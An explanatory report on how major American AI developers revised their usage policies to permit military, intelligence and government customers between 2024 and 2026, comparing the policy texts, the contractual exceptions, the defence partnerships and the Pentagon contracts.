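# How AI developers loosened their usage policies for military, intelligence and government customers, 2024 to 2026

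## What did AI developers forbid before 2024?

Between 2024 and 2026, the leading American AI developers loosened the written rules that had kept armed forces and intelligence agencies from using their models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, banned "military and warfare" uses until 10 January 2024, when it removed those words from its usage policy, the published rules on what customers may do with its models. The Intercept reported the change in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*. Two years later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the US Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's new name for the department. Google, Meta and Anthropic also rewrote their rules. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, sold to the military but kept its limits on mass domestic surveillance and on weapons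 that select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars a supplier from covered contracts. People disagree about why the developers changed their rules. Some think a rich and powerful customer reshaped what the developers had presented as their values. Others think the developers wrote broad bans before they had military customers to consider, and later reconsidered them for good reasons. Both views depend on how the old rules were worded and how much military use they actually prevented.

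### Where a limit on use can sit

A developer can limit the use of a model in four ways: through its public usage policy, its contract with a particular customer, the model's training, and the filters or monitoring around the model.

The developer alone writes the usage policy and can change it at any time. The page is public, but *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) observes that users tend not to read such terms and probably miss the updates too. Developers also don't have to point out what they have removed. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025) still has an entry for the day OpenAI removed its military ban, but it mentions only clearer wording and "more service-specific guidance". A reporter spotted the deletion.

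A contract makes the usage policy binding on a customer. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) required business customers to follow the company's policies, and Meta's *Llama 2 Community License* made the use policy part of the agreement. But a developer and a named customer can also agree to a contractual exception, a term permitting what the public policy forbids, quite possibly without anyone else ever learning of it. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of thirty developers and raised this possibility for weapons manufacturers. The developer and its clients would know where the models were being used, while regulators and the public might assume that the published policy applied to every customer.

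Developers build limits into a model by fine-tuning it to decline certain requests, a behavior called "refusal". In a statement that Amnesty International published, OpenAI (2026) distinguished "policy-level restrictions", which govern what users may do, from "model-level safeguards", which reduce the risk that the model helps with serious harm. Changing a model's refusals takes further training, so normally only the developer can do it. If the developer has released the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for download, anyone with the skill can. Users notice a refusal at once, but outsiders cannot test a version that only a government customer can access.

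A model's refusal may matter more to such a customer than any written policy, because it stops the work. Through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, The Intercept (2026) obtained a heavily redacted document in which the Pentagon sought an OpenAI model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that this was an earlier draft, that it had rejected the phrase and that the final agreement omits it. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed documents, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft.

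Filters and monitoring work from outside the model. A classifier, a program that labels text as permitted or forbidden, can block an answer before the user sees it, and the operator can search usage records for violations and suspend accounts. Whoever runs the servers controls these tools, whether that is the developer, a cloud company or the customer. Klyman compares enforcement on a developer's own online service to social network moderation, and considers strict enforcement nearly impossible once a customer runs the model on its own machines. Outsiders learn little in either case. Of ten leading developers that Stanford researchers examined in 2023, three disclosed how they enforced their policies and two gave users any justification for enforcement actions.

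Before 2024, nearly everything the public could read about developers' rules on military use was in usage policies or, in Google's case, a statement of principles. Developers have since argued over which kinds of safeguards deserve the most trust. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reports that OpenAI defended its 2026 agreement by contending that others had relied on usage policies, while it relied on contract terms, control over deployment and its own security-cleared staff.

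### Project Maven and Google's principles

Google already had a military contract when it wrote its rule. In September 2017 it had agreed to let the Defense Department use its AI tools to analyse drone footage for Project Maven, a Pentagon initiative. Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) described the contract as part of a push by Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, to win government customers from Amazon and others.

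In the spring of 2018, Google employees wrote an open letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In the letter, reprinted by IT-Online (2018), they said that Google "should not be in the business of war" and described Maven as a "customised AI surveillance engine". They asked Google to cancel the project and to publish and enforce a policy that neither the company nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. More than 3,100 people, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed by early April, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018). Some then resigned, though the number is uncertain. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote of dozens, while Peter Asaro, who supported the protest, cited a press report of "more than a dozen".

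On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. Six days later the company published its AI principles, which listed seven objectives and the applications it would not pursue. Google would not design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", anything likely to cause overall harm, and anything that conflicted with international law and human rights. On the same page it promised to keep working with governments and the military in many other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

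Google promised much less than the letter had asked for. The employees wanted it to build no warfare technology, but Google gave up weapons and kept the military as a customer. It is unclear whether the weapons clause would have ruled out Maven, whose software picks out objects in drone video. The software itself injures nobody, and its principal purpose could be described as finding objects. But if a missile strike followed, one could just as fairly say that the software directly facilitated injury. The surveillance clause depends on norms that Google did not specify.

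The principles also covered only what Google itself would "design or deploy", and other documents set the rules for its customers. When Klyman compared developers' use policies in April 2024, Google's did not explicitly ban weapons-related content, though it did forbid "tracking or monitoring people without their consent".

*Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023), a doctoral thesis, concluded that the AI industry found the Defense Department an attractive customer, and that procurement law and practice were among the largest obstacles to working with it. The Maven letter had given many people the opposite impression, that the industry wanted nothing to do with the Pentagon. Bowne surveyed business decision-makers at AI firms and then interviewed some of them. The survey covered their trust in the department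 to use AI ethically, their comfort with lethal uses of their own technology, and their worries that military work would harm the firm's image. Bowne was a military lawyer looking for ways to help the department buy more AI, and the people surveyed ran businesses, so the findings cannot be taken as the views of engineers like those who signed the letter. The research also dates from a time when chatbot developers had hardly begun selling to governments.

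### The bans at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic

OpenAI's rule was blunter than Google's and applied directly to customers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023), in force from February of that year, covered all users of its models, tools and services. The disallowed uses included "high risk government decision-making" and "activity that has high risk of physical harm". The Intercept reported that OpenAI listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples of the latter. Customers who broke the rules could expect OpenAI to ask them to change their products, and to lose their accounts after repeated or serious violations.

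Meta's clause had the same structure. Its *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, which governed a model that anyone could download after accepting the licence, barred users from assisting activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm to individuals". The first item on the list that followed covered "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and anything subject to US arms export rules. This was the broadest of these policies on military use, and by naming espionage it also covered the work of intelligence agencies. It was also the hardest to enforce because, as Klyman explains, the model ran on users' own computers, where Meta could neither filter nor monitor its use.

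Both companies treated military use as a kind of physical harm. Taken literally, their bans covered an army's payroll work as well as its weapons. The wording leaves some room for a narrower reading, in which only military activity that endangers somebody counts, but "military" on its own describes a customer more than an activity. A ban that covers harmless paperwork might sensibly be revised, which is one argument for the developers' later changes. Not everyone obeyed the rule. In January 2024, The Intercept looked through the custom chatbots on offer at OpenAI and found signs that US military personnel were already using them to speed up paperwork.

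Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), effective from 15 September, had no general military ban of this kind, but it prohibited using the company's products to "design, market, help distribute or utilize weapons", explosives or other systems designed to harm or kill people. A separate list of forbidden business uses included "covertly tracking, targeting, or surveilling individuals". Anthropic defined this as searching for information on a person or group to track, target or report on their identity, and gave facial recognition, predictive policing and "battlefield management applications" as examples.

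An army could therefore have used Claude to translate manuals or plan the delivery of spare parts without breaking any term written for armies. An intelligence agency would have had more trouble, since much of its work is gathering information on individuals and groups. Anthropic was stricter with the police. It banned "any law enforcement application" but allowed American police to use Claude for office work, for analysing data to find missing persons, and for some other purposes that did not impair anyone's liberty or rights. The policy had no such ban or list of exceptions for the armed forces. Anthropic seems to have had domestic policing more clearly in mind than war when it drafted the policy.

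### Sales through partners, and rules without a test

In June 2023, OpenAI's policy still excluded "military and warfare", but the Defense Department could get its models through Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor and a major defence contractor. Microsoft announced that month that customers of Azure Government, its cloud service for American public bodies, could use the models, and the Defense Department was one of those customers. Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Is Bringing OpenAI’s GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies* (2023) reported that an official had confirmed that the Defense Technical Information Center, which collects and shares military research, would experiment with them. Microsoft also said that data sent to the models would stay within its service, which suggests that OpenAI had little chance of checking how they were used.

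That October Microsoft went further, in a presentation at a Defense Department training seminar. The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024) found that Microsoft had suggested, among other uses, using OpenAI's image generator to make pictures for training battle management systems, the software commanders use to follow a fight and coordinate fire. Microsoft said this was only a potential use and that it had not begun any such work. OpenAI said that it had no part in the presentation, had sold nothing to the department and prohibited the use of its tools to develop weapons. But Microsoft said that its own policies would apply if the Pentagon used an OpenAI tool through a Microsoft contract. On that account, a customer excluded by OpenAI's policy could still buy OpenAI's tools through Microsoft. Fortune (2025) later reported that the Israeli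 military had bought OpenAI's models this way.

The problem went beyond these two companies. Klyman found that developers often failed to specify whether their policies applied to a cloud provider's customers, or whether the provider had to enforce them. Amazon made users of its Bedrock service accept a separate agreement for each model, which often referred to the developer's policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now expressly covers people who use Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers.

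It was unclear whether OpenAI would have enforced its ban against a direct government customer. In March 2023 an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets maps and satellite images for the military and the spy agencies, told a conference that he expected tools like ChatGPT to help predict things his analysts might miss. For *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023), The Intercept asked OpenAI how it would apply its policy to such use. A spokesperson sent a link to the policy and declined to comment further. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, took this response as proof of "the weakness of leaving it to companies to police themselves".

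That judgement is a little harsh. Klyman points out that a written restriction can deter people even if nobody enforces it, because most firms are not bad actors and will follow a clear rule. A cautious contractor may well have read Meta's clause and chosen another model, and such decisions leave no trace. Still, a ban costs a company little revenue while no large buyer is asking for what it forbids, and by its own account OpenAI had no Pentagon sales for its ban to interrupt. Of these four companies, only Google had publicly given up a Pentagon contract before 2024. It did so under pressure from its staff, a few days before it had a written rule.

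## Which rules did OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google change in 2024 and 2025?

Between January 2024 and February 2025, all four companies changed their rules on military or intelligence work. OpenAI and Google deleted prohibitions from their public documents, which changed the rules for everyone. Anthropic and Meta kept their public bans but exempted certain governments.

| Developer and date | Public rule before | What changed | How the developer announced it | Reason it gave |
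|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 10 January 2024 | No "weapons development", no "military and warfare" | "Military and warfare" went; a ban on developing or using weapons stayed | A rewritten policy page, with a changelog entry about clearer guidance | Clarity, and room to discuss national security work |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | No weapons work and no tracking of people without consent | Contractual exceptions for selected government agencies | A news post and a new paragraph in the policy | Fitting the terms to agencies' missions and legal powers |
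| Meta, November 2024 | No military, warfare or espionage uses of Llama | An exemption for national security agencies and contractors in the US and four allied countries | A blog post, and a statement to reporters about the allies | American security, and competition with China over open models |
| Google, 4 February 2025 | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | The whole list of barred applications went | A blog post about Google's yearly report on responsible AI | AI is now a general-purpose technology, and democracies should lead in it |

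### OpenAI drops "military and warfare"

OpenAI removed references to the military and war from the usage policy it published on 10 January 2024. It told users not to harm themselves or others, for example by developing or using weapons, injuring people, destroying property or breaching the security of computer systems. The wording on weapons was slightly broader than in the old policy, which had named only their development.

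OpenAI removed the military ban while rewriting the whole page, so the deletion was easy to miss. Bai (2024), in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, recorded the rewrite for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms. Bai explained that OpenAI had sorted its prohibitions into three lists and that the "universal" list included the earlier restrictions, reworded and with more examples. Bai noted details as small as a ban on profanity in the names of custom chatbots, but did not mention the removal of the military ban.

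Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, gave The Intercept two explanations. The first was that OpenAI wanted principles that were easy to remember, because ordinary users could now build their own chatbots. He described "Don't harm others" as broad but easy to grasp. Felix declined to say whether that principle ruled out all military use, and wrote only that nobody, including the military, could use the technology for the listed harms.

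Felix gave a more practical reason in a later email, writing that OpenAI wanted to pursue some "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Felix said the goal of the update was "to provide clarity and the ability to have these discussions".

This second explanation is more informative, because Felix was in effect conceding that the old wording got in the way of work OpenAI wanted to do. The old wording was unclear, since DARPA is part of the Defense Department and a tool OpenAI built with it might count as military even if it only protected hospitals from hackers. OpenAI could have fixed that with an exception for defensive cybersecurity, but it dropped the words for every armed force and every purpose.

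The Intercept asked several experts to compare the two versions. One was Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, who had earlier written a paper with OpenAI researchers that flagged the risk of military use. Khlaaf thought OpenAI had moved from safety towards legality. The old policy clearly excluded weapons development and war, she argued, while the new one "emphasizes flexibility and compliance with the law", and much of what armies do is lawful. The Independent quoted a line from the new policy that fits her reading, where OpenAI told users they should have "the flexibility to use our services as you see fit". Her objection holds for military work in general but is weaker on weapons, because OpenAI still banned developing them, even where the law allowed it.

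Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied AI since the 1970s, suggested that OpenAI could now support a military's "operational infrastructures" as long as the work did not involve weapons development in a narrow sense. Suchman saw weapons as part of a larger system that includes command and control, and thought it would be "disingenuous" to help run that system while claiming to have no part in the use of weapons. OpenAI had given no way to tell, for example, whether an officer who has a model summarise drone reports while choosing what to bomb is using it to "use weapons". Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute also called the new language vague, said that it left enforcement uncertain, and questioned the timing, given the use of AI for targeting in Gaza.

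OpenAI replaced its blanket ban on military use with a narrower one. "Clarified" describes the change less accurately than "ended" or "narrowed", because the old page made clear where military customers stood, and after the rewrite even the company's spokesperson would not say. Payroll, translation and network defence became acceptable, or at least arguable, while designing a missile remained forbidden. It was unclear whether the new policy allowed most of the uses that people argue about, such as intelligence analysis and the planning of operations.

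By October 2025, OpenAI barred the use of its services for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". As written, this is stricter than the January 2024 rule, because an agency now needs approval even for a harmless purpose. Outsiders can learn little from the policy page about what agencies may do, since that depends on approvals OpenAI does not have to publish.

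### Anthropic writes exceptions for chosen agencies

In a post called *Expanding access to Claude for government*, Anthropic announced that it had written "a set of contractual exceptions to our general Usage Policy" for "carefully selected government agencies". It also said that two of its models were now available in Amazon's online marketplace for American intelligence agencies. The post was online by 26 June 2024, when a user of a British investors' forum quoted it in *Claude goes to War?* (2024).

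The exceptions allowed "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis". Anthropic gave three examples: fighting human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activity early enough for diplomats to prevent it. All other restrictions stayed, including those on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. The exceptions covered only models rated AI Safety Level 2 in Anthropic's scheme for matching safeguards to the dangers of a model's abilities, so a more capable model with a higher rating would not automatically qualify.

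Intelligence agencies needed an exception to Anthropic's surveillance rules because they rarely get consent from the people they track. The policy that took effect on 6 June 2024 forbade customers to "target or track a person's physical location, emotional state, or communication without their consent".

Hardly anyone would object to the examples of foreign intelligence analysis that Anthropic chose, but the category is much wider. It also includes working out where a militia commander sleeps. If an air force then bombs the house, it is hard to say whether the analyst used Claude for intelligence, which the exception permitted, or for the use of a weapon, which Anthropic still prohibited. Google's promise about technology that would "directly facilitate injury" had raised the same difficulty over Project Maven.

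Anthropic also added a paragraph to the public policy reserving the right to sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that tailor the restrictions to the customer's "public mission and legal authorities". The contract's own restrictions and safeguards must be adequate "in Anthropic's judgment". Two archived versions of the policy have the same effective date, 6 June 2024, and appear identical except that only one includes this paragraph. Presumably Anthropic added it later in June without changing the date.

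The paragraph gives Anthropic more freedom than the announcement suggests. Anthropic named one permitted activity in the announcement and several that remained prohibited, but the policy does not restrict which prohibitions a contract may relax. Anthropic could therefore agree to wider exceptions later without editing the public page again. Still, Anthropic was more open than OpenAI had been in January, because it told the public that exceptions existed, roughly what they allowed, and what they did not.

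Anthropic's 2023 policy forbade customers to design, market or "utilize" weapons. Anthropic said in the announcement that its restriction on using weapons remained, but the June 2024 policy text lists only "produce, modify, design, market, or distribute". The omission looks more like loose drafting than a concession, because the same policy banned facilitating "any act of violence" against people or property and kept "battlefield management applications" among its examples of forbidden tracking.

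In the same revision, Anthropic tightened some rules on state power. Its *Updating our Usage Policy* explained that customers could no longer use Claude to infer someone's race or religious beliefs from biometric data, to build systems that recognise emotions for purposes like interrogation, or to pick out material for a government to censor. The censorship rule applied in every country where Anthropic offered its products. These stricter public rules can be reconciled with the private exceptions Anthropic wrote at about the same time, because the public policy has to cover police forces and ministries that Anthropic knows nothing about, while it can choose which agencies get a special contract.

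Anthropic's help page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, as it stood in December 2025, lists what the company considers when choosing which government agencies receive exceptions: the model's suitability for the task, the agency's legal authority, the safeguards against misuse and mistakes, the degree of independent and democratic oversight, and the agency's willingness to keep up a dialogue with Anthropic. The uses that remain forbidden include domestic surveillance, which the 2024 announcement had not mentioned by name. The page does not name any agency that has received an exception.

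### Meta exempts the United States and four allies

In early November 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, confirmed in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Meta was making its Llama models available to American agencies working on defence and national security, and to the private companies that supported them (Clegg, 2024). The post does not mention that Meta's acceptable use policy prohibited military, warfare and espionage projects. NDTV reported that the prohibition was still in place and that Meta was "making an exception" for American defence agencies and their contractors.

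Meta then extended the exception to government agencies and contractors in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, a representative told Mobile World Live. These countries and the United States make up the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance.

A few days before Clegg's post, news outlets reported that Chinese researchers with military ties had built on Llama. Meta's ban applied to them too, but Meta could not enforce it on downloaded models, so it was more likely to deter American defence contractors than a Chinese military institute. This was a good argument for an exception, but Clegg did not make it or mention the reports.

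Some of the work Clegg described was clearly under way before Meta published his post, so Meta may have permitted some defence uses before it told the public. According to Clegg, Lockheed Martin had already incorporated Llama into its own AI platform, and Oracle was building on Llama to help technicians repair aircraft. Clegg named fourteen partner companies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril, and Meta is unlikely to have recruited them all in the few days between the reports and the post. The reports may still have affected when Meta published it.

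Clegg said that Meta, as an American company that owed much of its success to the country's "entrepreneurial spirit and democratic values", wanted to support the security and prosperity of the United States and its closest allies. He also said that China and other rivals were investing heavily in their own open models, and he expected the world to settle on one open standard, as it had with the Linux operating system. He argued that it would be better for democracies if that standard were American, and that adoption by the American government would help bring that about.

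Clegg mentioned some mild uses, such as logistics, tracking terrorist financing and strengthening cyber defences. But Clegg also described how Scale AI, a company that prepares data and models for customers, was adapting Llama for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities", which is much closer to fighting. Clegg did not list any uses that were off limits to the exempted governments. Clegg wrote that the "countries leveraging AI for national security" are responsible for using it ethically and lawfully, and referred to a political declaration on military AI that the United States and many allies have endorsed. Meta thus left to governments certain decisions that Anthropic had kept for itself by listing what its exceptions did not cover.

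Meta's ban had applied to certain activities whoever carried them out, but now it depended on the user. An American spy agency could use Llama for espionage, while the Brazilian army would break the terms even by using it for a noncombat task such as planning a parade. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described Meta's decision as "a major change in its policy on military applications". That description is fair, though the public wording of the ban had not changed.

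### Google withdraws its list

Google's 2018 AI principles included a list of four "applications we will not pursue". The list was still online on 30 January 2025, according to a news report republished by Jewish World Review. On 4 February, Google replaced the principles with a new set that has no such list.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced the new principles in Google's *Responsible AI*, a post that opens with the company's yearly progress report and an update to its safety framework. They wrote that Google was "updating" its principles to focus on three tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. They did not say that the promises on weapons and surveillance were gone. Google also added a one-line note at the top of the 2018 page saying it had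 "made updates". Fortune (2025) reported that when the news agency AFP asked about the missing promises, a spokesperson referred it to the *Responsible AI* post.

Hassabis and Manyika gave several reasons for the revision. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, as pervasive as mobile phones. The G7 countries, standards bodies and individual democracies had published their own frameworks, so companies could look to common standards. They also cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". They believed democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that "protects people, promotes global growth, and supports national security".

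Only the last of these reasons has much to do with the military, and it is incomplete. Google had never refused to work with the military as such, so "democracies should lead" justifies removing the weapons pledge only if democracies need Google's help with weapons, or if the pledge had been blocking other work they needed. Hassabis and Manyika argued neither point. They also didn't make another possible argument, that a test based on a technology's "principal purpose" makes little sense for a model that can do almost anything.

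The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the loss of all four pledges, writing, "Those principles are gone now." Google did drop all four as promises not to do something, but parts of two survive in a weaker form. The pledge on overall harm had always let Google go ahead where it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks, and Google now applies that test to its AI work in general. Google also still refers to international law and human rights, but now as something to align with through "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". Nothing replaces the pledges on weapons and surveillance. International law permits most conventional weapons, so a company can comply with it fully and still build them.

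Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, complained to Google about how it had announced the change. In a letter that his office published, he argued that the post came closest to acknowledging the deletions in a phrase about pursuing AI "responsibly", which he called vague. This is slightly unfair to Hassabis and Manyika, who also promised that Google's work would stay consistent with international law and human rights. But Markey was right on the main point, because a reader who did not remember the old list could have finished the post without learning that Google had ever made a promise about weapons.

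Hassabis and Manyika added that Google would consider whether a project required "bespoke research and development" or relied on general-purpose technology already widely available. Google had promised in 2018 to weigh the same distinction when it judged whether a use was likely to be harmful. The distinction matters more without the weapons pledge, because Google can presumably defend selling a standard product to an army more easily than designing a targeting system for one.

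AFP noted that the change came weeks after Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, attended Donald Trump's inauguration. The timing suggests a link but does not prove one. Google had also never promised to keep its principles permanently. In 2018 it called them "concrete standards", but on the same page it announced "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time".

### The current texts

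Google's *Our AI Principles* has barely changed since. It still consists of the three tenets, with a few commitments under each, and rules out no application. ConductAtlas, which automatically archives companies' terms, had recorded no change to the document as of its last capture, on 21 October 2026. As Hassabis and Manyika mentioned, Google's separate terms for customers do contain prohibitions, for example on illegal use.

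Anthropic's public rules have become longer and more specific. Anthropic (2025) added a section on hacking and other malicious computer activity, which took effect that September. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026. Anthropic said in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that most of the changes clarified existing rules, and that it had drawn on misuse it had seen in the past year, including in weapons development and surveillance.

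The weapons section now prohibits developing or operating software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement", and putting weapons on drones or other unmanned vehicles. This covers much of what Suchman had in mind in 2024, which included the systems around a weapon as well as the weapon itself. On surveillance, Anthropic forbids tracking people without their consent through their location, movements, communications, online activities or associations, even if the customer only analyses data that someone else has already collected. Customers also may not build or improve surveillance tools for such tracking. "Battlefield management" is still on the list of examples, and Anthropic still does not explain the term.

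Anthropic's new policy is looser in a few places than the June 2024 version. Anthropic used to forbid marketing or distributing weapons, and now forbids acquiring, selling or transferring them illegally. It used to ban all official law enforcement applications, with a few exceptions. Now it bans using Claude to make or suggest decisions such as whom to investigate or arrest, along with any police use that impairs people's liberty or rights, and it expressly permits the police to use Claude for legal research and analysis. The policy also says its rules "do not categorically prohibit use by any particular industry", so an arms manufacturer may use Claude for accounting.

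Anthropic's public policy still contains the paragraph on government contracts, word for word, so the policy is a poor guide to what the company's government customers may do. Its public bans cover all targeting software and the tracking of even one person without consent. The two limits that Anthropic defended against the Pentagon are far narrower, covering only mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

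OpenAI's current policy, effective 20 November 2026, has a similar gap between the public rule and the exceptions. Its weapons clause is broader than it was in January 2024. It prohibits "weapons development, procurement, or use", explicitly including conventional weapons as well as chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive ones. Customers need OpenAI's approval for national security and intelligence purposes, and now also for law enforcement. They may not automate high-stakes actions in these fields without human review.

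But OpenAI may also grant a particular partner "case-by-case exceptions to certain restrictions" for a particular use and on particular conditions, which it may put in a written agreement. Existing agreements continue to apply under the new policy, including any express permissions in them, according to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026).

OpenAI limits the exceptions through principles that it published in a separate document on 8 July 2026 and has now incorporated into the policy. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), David Kris, an outside national security expert, helped to run the process and gave an independent judgement, and OpenAI held listening sessions for its staff. This time the company described the result as "an evolution in our approach" rather than a clarification, and attributed it to changes in AI's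 capabilities, in safeguards and in the threats that countries face.

OpenAI will not support three kinds of use for any partner. The first is mass domestic surveillance, which it defines to include "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring of people within a country and collection of data about them, and using AI to retaliate against them for exercising their rights. A programme that a legislature has authorised with some restrictions might therefore fall outside the definition. The second is using AI to evade the law or official oversight, or to help commit war crimes. The third is leaving high-stakes decisions, including decisions to use force, to a system without "appropriate human judgment and accountability".

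Beyond these limits, OpenAI rules out very little in advance. It does not exclude offensive military operations, because it thinks the line between offence and defence depends too much on purpose and context to be useful. It also does not exclude work on targeting, though it promises "heightened scrutiny" of systems that automate substantial parts of the process. In 2024 its spokesperson had said that nobody, including the military, was allowed to use its technology to injure others.

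The passage on human judgement matters most. OpenAI will not support systems that choose and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters". It says appropriate judgement "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People must decide beforehand what type of target the system may attack, for how long, in what area and under which constraints. A drone that searched a given valley for tanks for two hours, and destroyed those it found without further human approval, could apparently meet this standard. Anthropic's limit would forbid the same drone as a fully autonomous weapon, because no person would decide on each attack.

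## What have developers supplied to military and intelligence customers?

American developers made most of their known military and intelligence deals after November 2024. Some customers got the same models as everyone else, running on more secure computers. Others got models that the developer had trained, configured or hosted specifically for government and did not offer to the public. From the summer of 2025, the Pentagon also paid for briefings, exercises and advice from the developers' staff.

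### Partnerships with defence contractors

Anthropic reached the Pentagon's classified networks through Palantir, a data analytics company with many military customers. On 7 November 2024, the two companies announced that American intelligence and defence agencies could use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's software. Palantir ran the models on Amazon's cloud, in an environment accredited at Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's standard for cloud systems that hold secret information. This gave Anthropic a long lead over other developers. In March 2026, the New York Times article *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still not using models from Google, OpenAI or Elon Musk's company xAI on its classified systems.

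The partners mostly described desk work, such as processing large amounts of data, finding patterns and reviewing documents. But they also said Claude would help officials make decisions in "time-sensitive situations", though the officials would keep the authority to decide. That goes beyond the foreign intelligence analysis Anthropic had described in June, when it announced its first exceptions for government agencies. Anthropic may have agreed to a wider exception by November, or it may have thought it didn't need one because its public policy had never banned military customers as such. The partners did not mention the policy in their announcement.

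A month later, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril. In *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), the two companies said they would improve the systems that protect American and allied troops from drones. They planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats and operations so that the models could compile urgent information and reduce human operators' workload. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) described anti-drone systems as the partnership's initial focus.

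It is unclear how this air-defence work fitted OpenAI's usage policy, which at the time prohibited users from developing or using weapons or destroying property. A system that shoots down drones is a weapon and destroys property, even if it protects soldiers. OpenAI's models might only inform the person who decides to fire, but the companies also wrote of helping to "respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time", and they did not say where the models' role would end. OpenAI was working on air defence by December 2024, although when it dropped its military ban that January, its spokesperson had given cybersecurity tools as the example of what the company wanted to build.

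Meta's Llama reached the armed forces through other companies, which could adapt it because they had the weights. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American defence projects that use, or probably use, language models. One is Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 that Scale AI fine-tuned to propose courses of action and analyse adversaries. Another is Thunderforge, a planning system that the Pentagon commissioned in March 2025 from a team including Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. The Pentagon wanted it to draft operations plans and orders and test them in automated war games, first for its Indo-Pacific and European commands.

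### Products for government

OpenAI announced its first government product, ChatGPT Gov, in January 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025), agencies could install it in their own part of Microsoft's Azure cloud, which made it easier to meet security and privacy rules. It ran GPT-4o, the same model the public used, and the usual usage policies applied. More than 90,000 people at over 3,500 federal, state and local agencies had used ChatGPT since 2024, for jobs like translation in Minnesota and basic coding at the Air Force Research Laboratory.

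OpenAI added that it was considering Azure's classified regions. By the summer of 2025, Microsoft had approval to offer OpenAI's models at the highest level of classification, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools*. This is consistent with the later report that the Pentagon was not yet using them on classified systems, since an agency can approve a product long before using it.

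In June 2025, Anthropic went further and announced models it had built only for national security customers. The company said in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using them. *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) cited a person familiar with the product, who said the models could run in top secret environments. Anthropic suggested uses ranging from intelligence analysis and threat assessment to "strategic planning and operational support", a much wider range than it had described a year earlier.

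Later that month OpenAI (2025) gathered its public-sector work under the name OpenAI for Government. It offered agencies its standard products, practical support and "custom models for national security, offered on a limited basis". It did not explain how the custom models differed from the public ones.

Civilian agencies could get some of these companies' products cheaply. Washington Technology reported that Google agreed in April 2025 to a temporary 71% discount on its Workspace office software for government customers. OpenAI has advertised a multi-year agreement under which federal, state, local and tribal governments pay nothing for access to ChatGPT, which normally costs $15 per user per month, and eligible organisations pay half price for usage. At those prices, the developers were presumably more interested in getting officials used to their products than in immediate revenue.

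### The four Pentagon contracts

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each had a ceiling of $200 million, which the Pentagon had not promised to spend in full. The CDAO wanted the companies to develop "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, for a range of military missions (CDAO, 2025). Anthropic described its contract as a two-year "other transaction agreement" for prototypes, which lets the Pentagon avoid many of its usual procurement rules.

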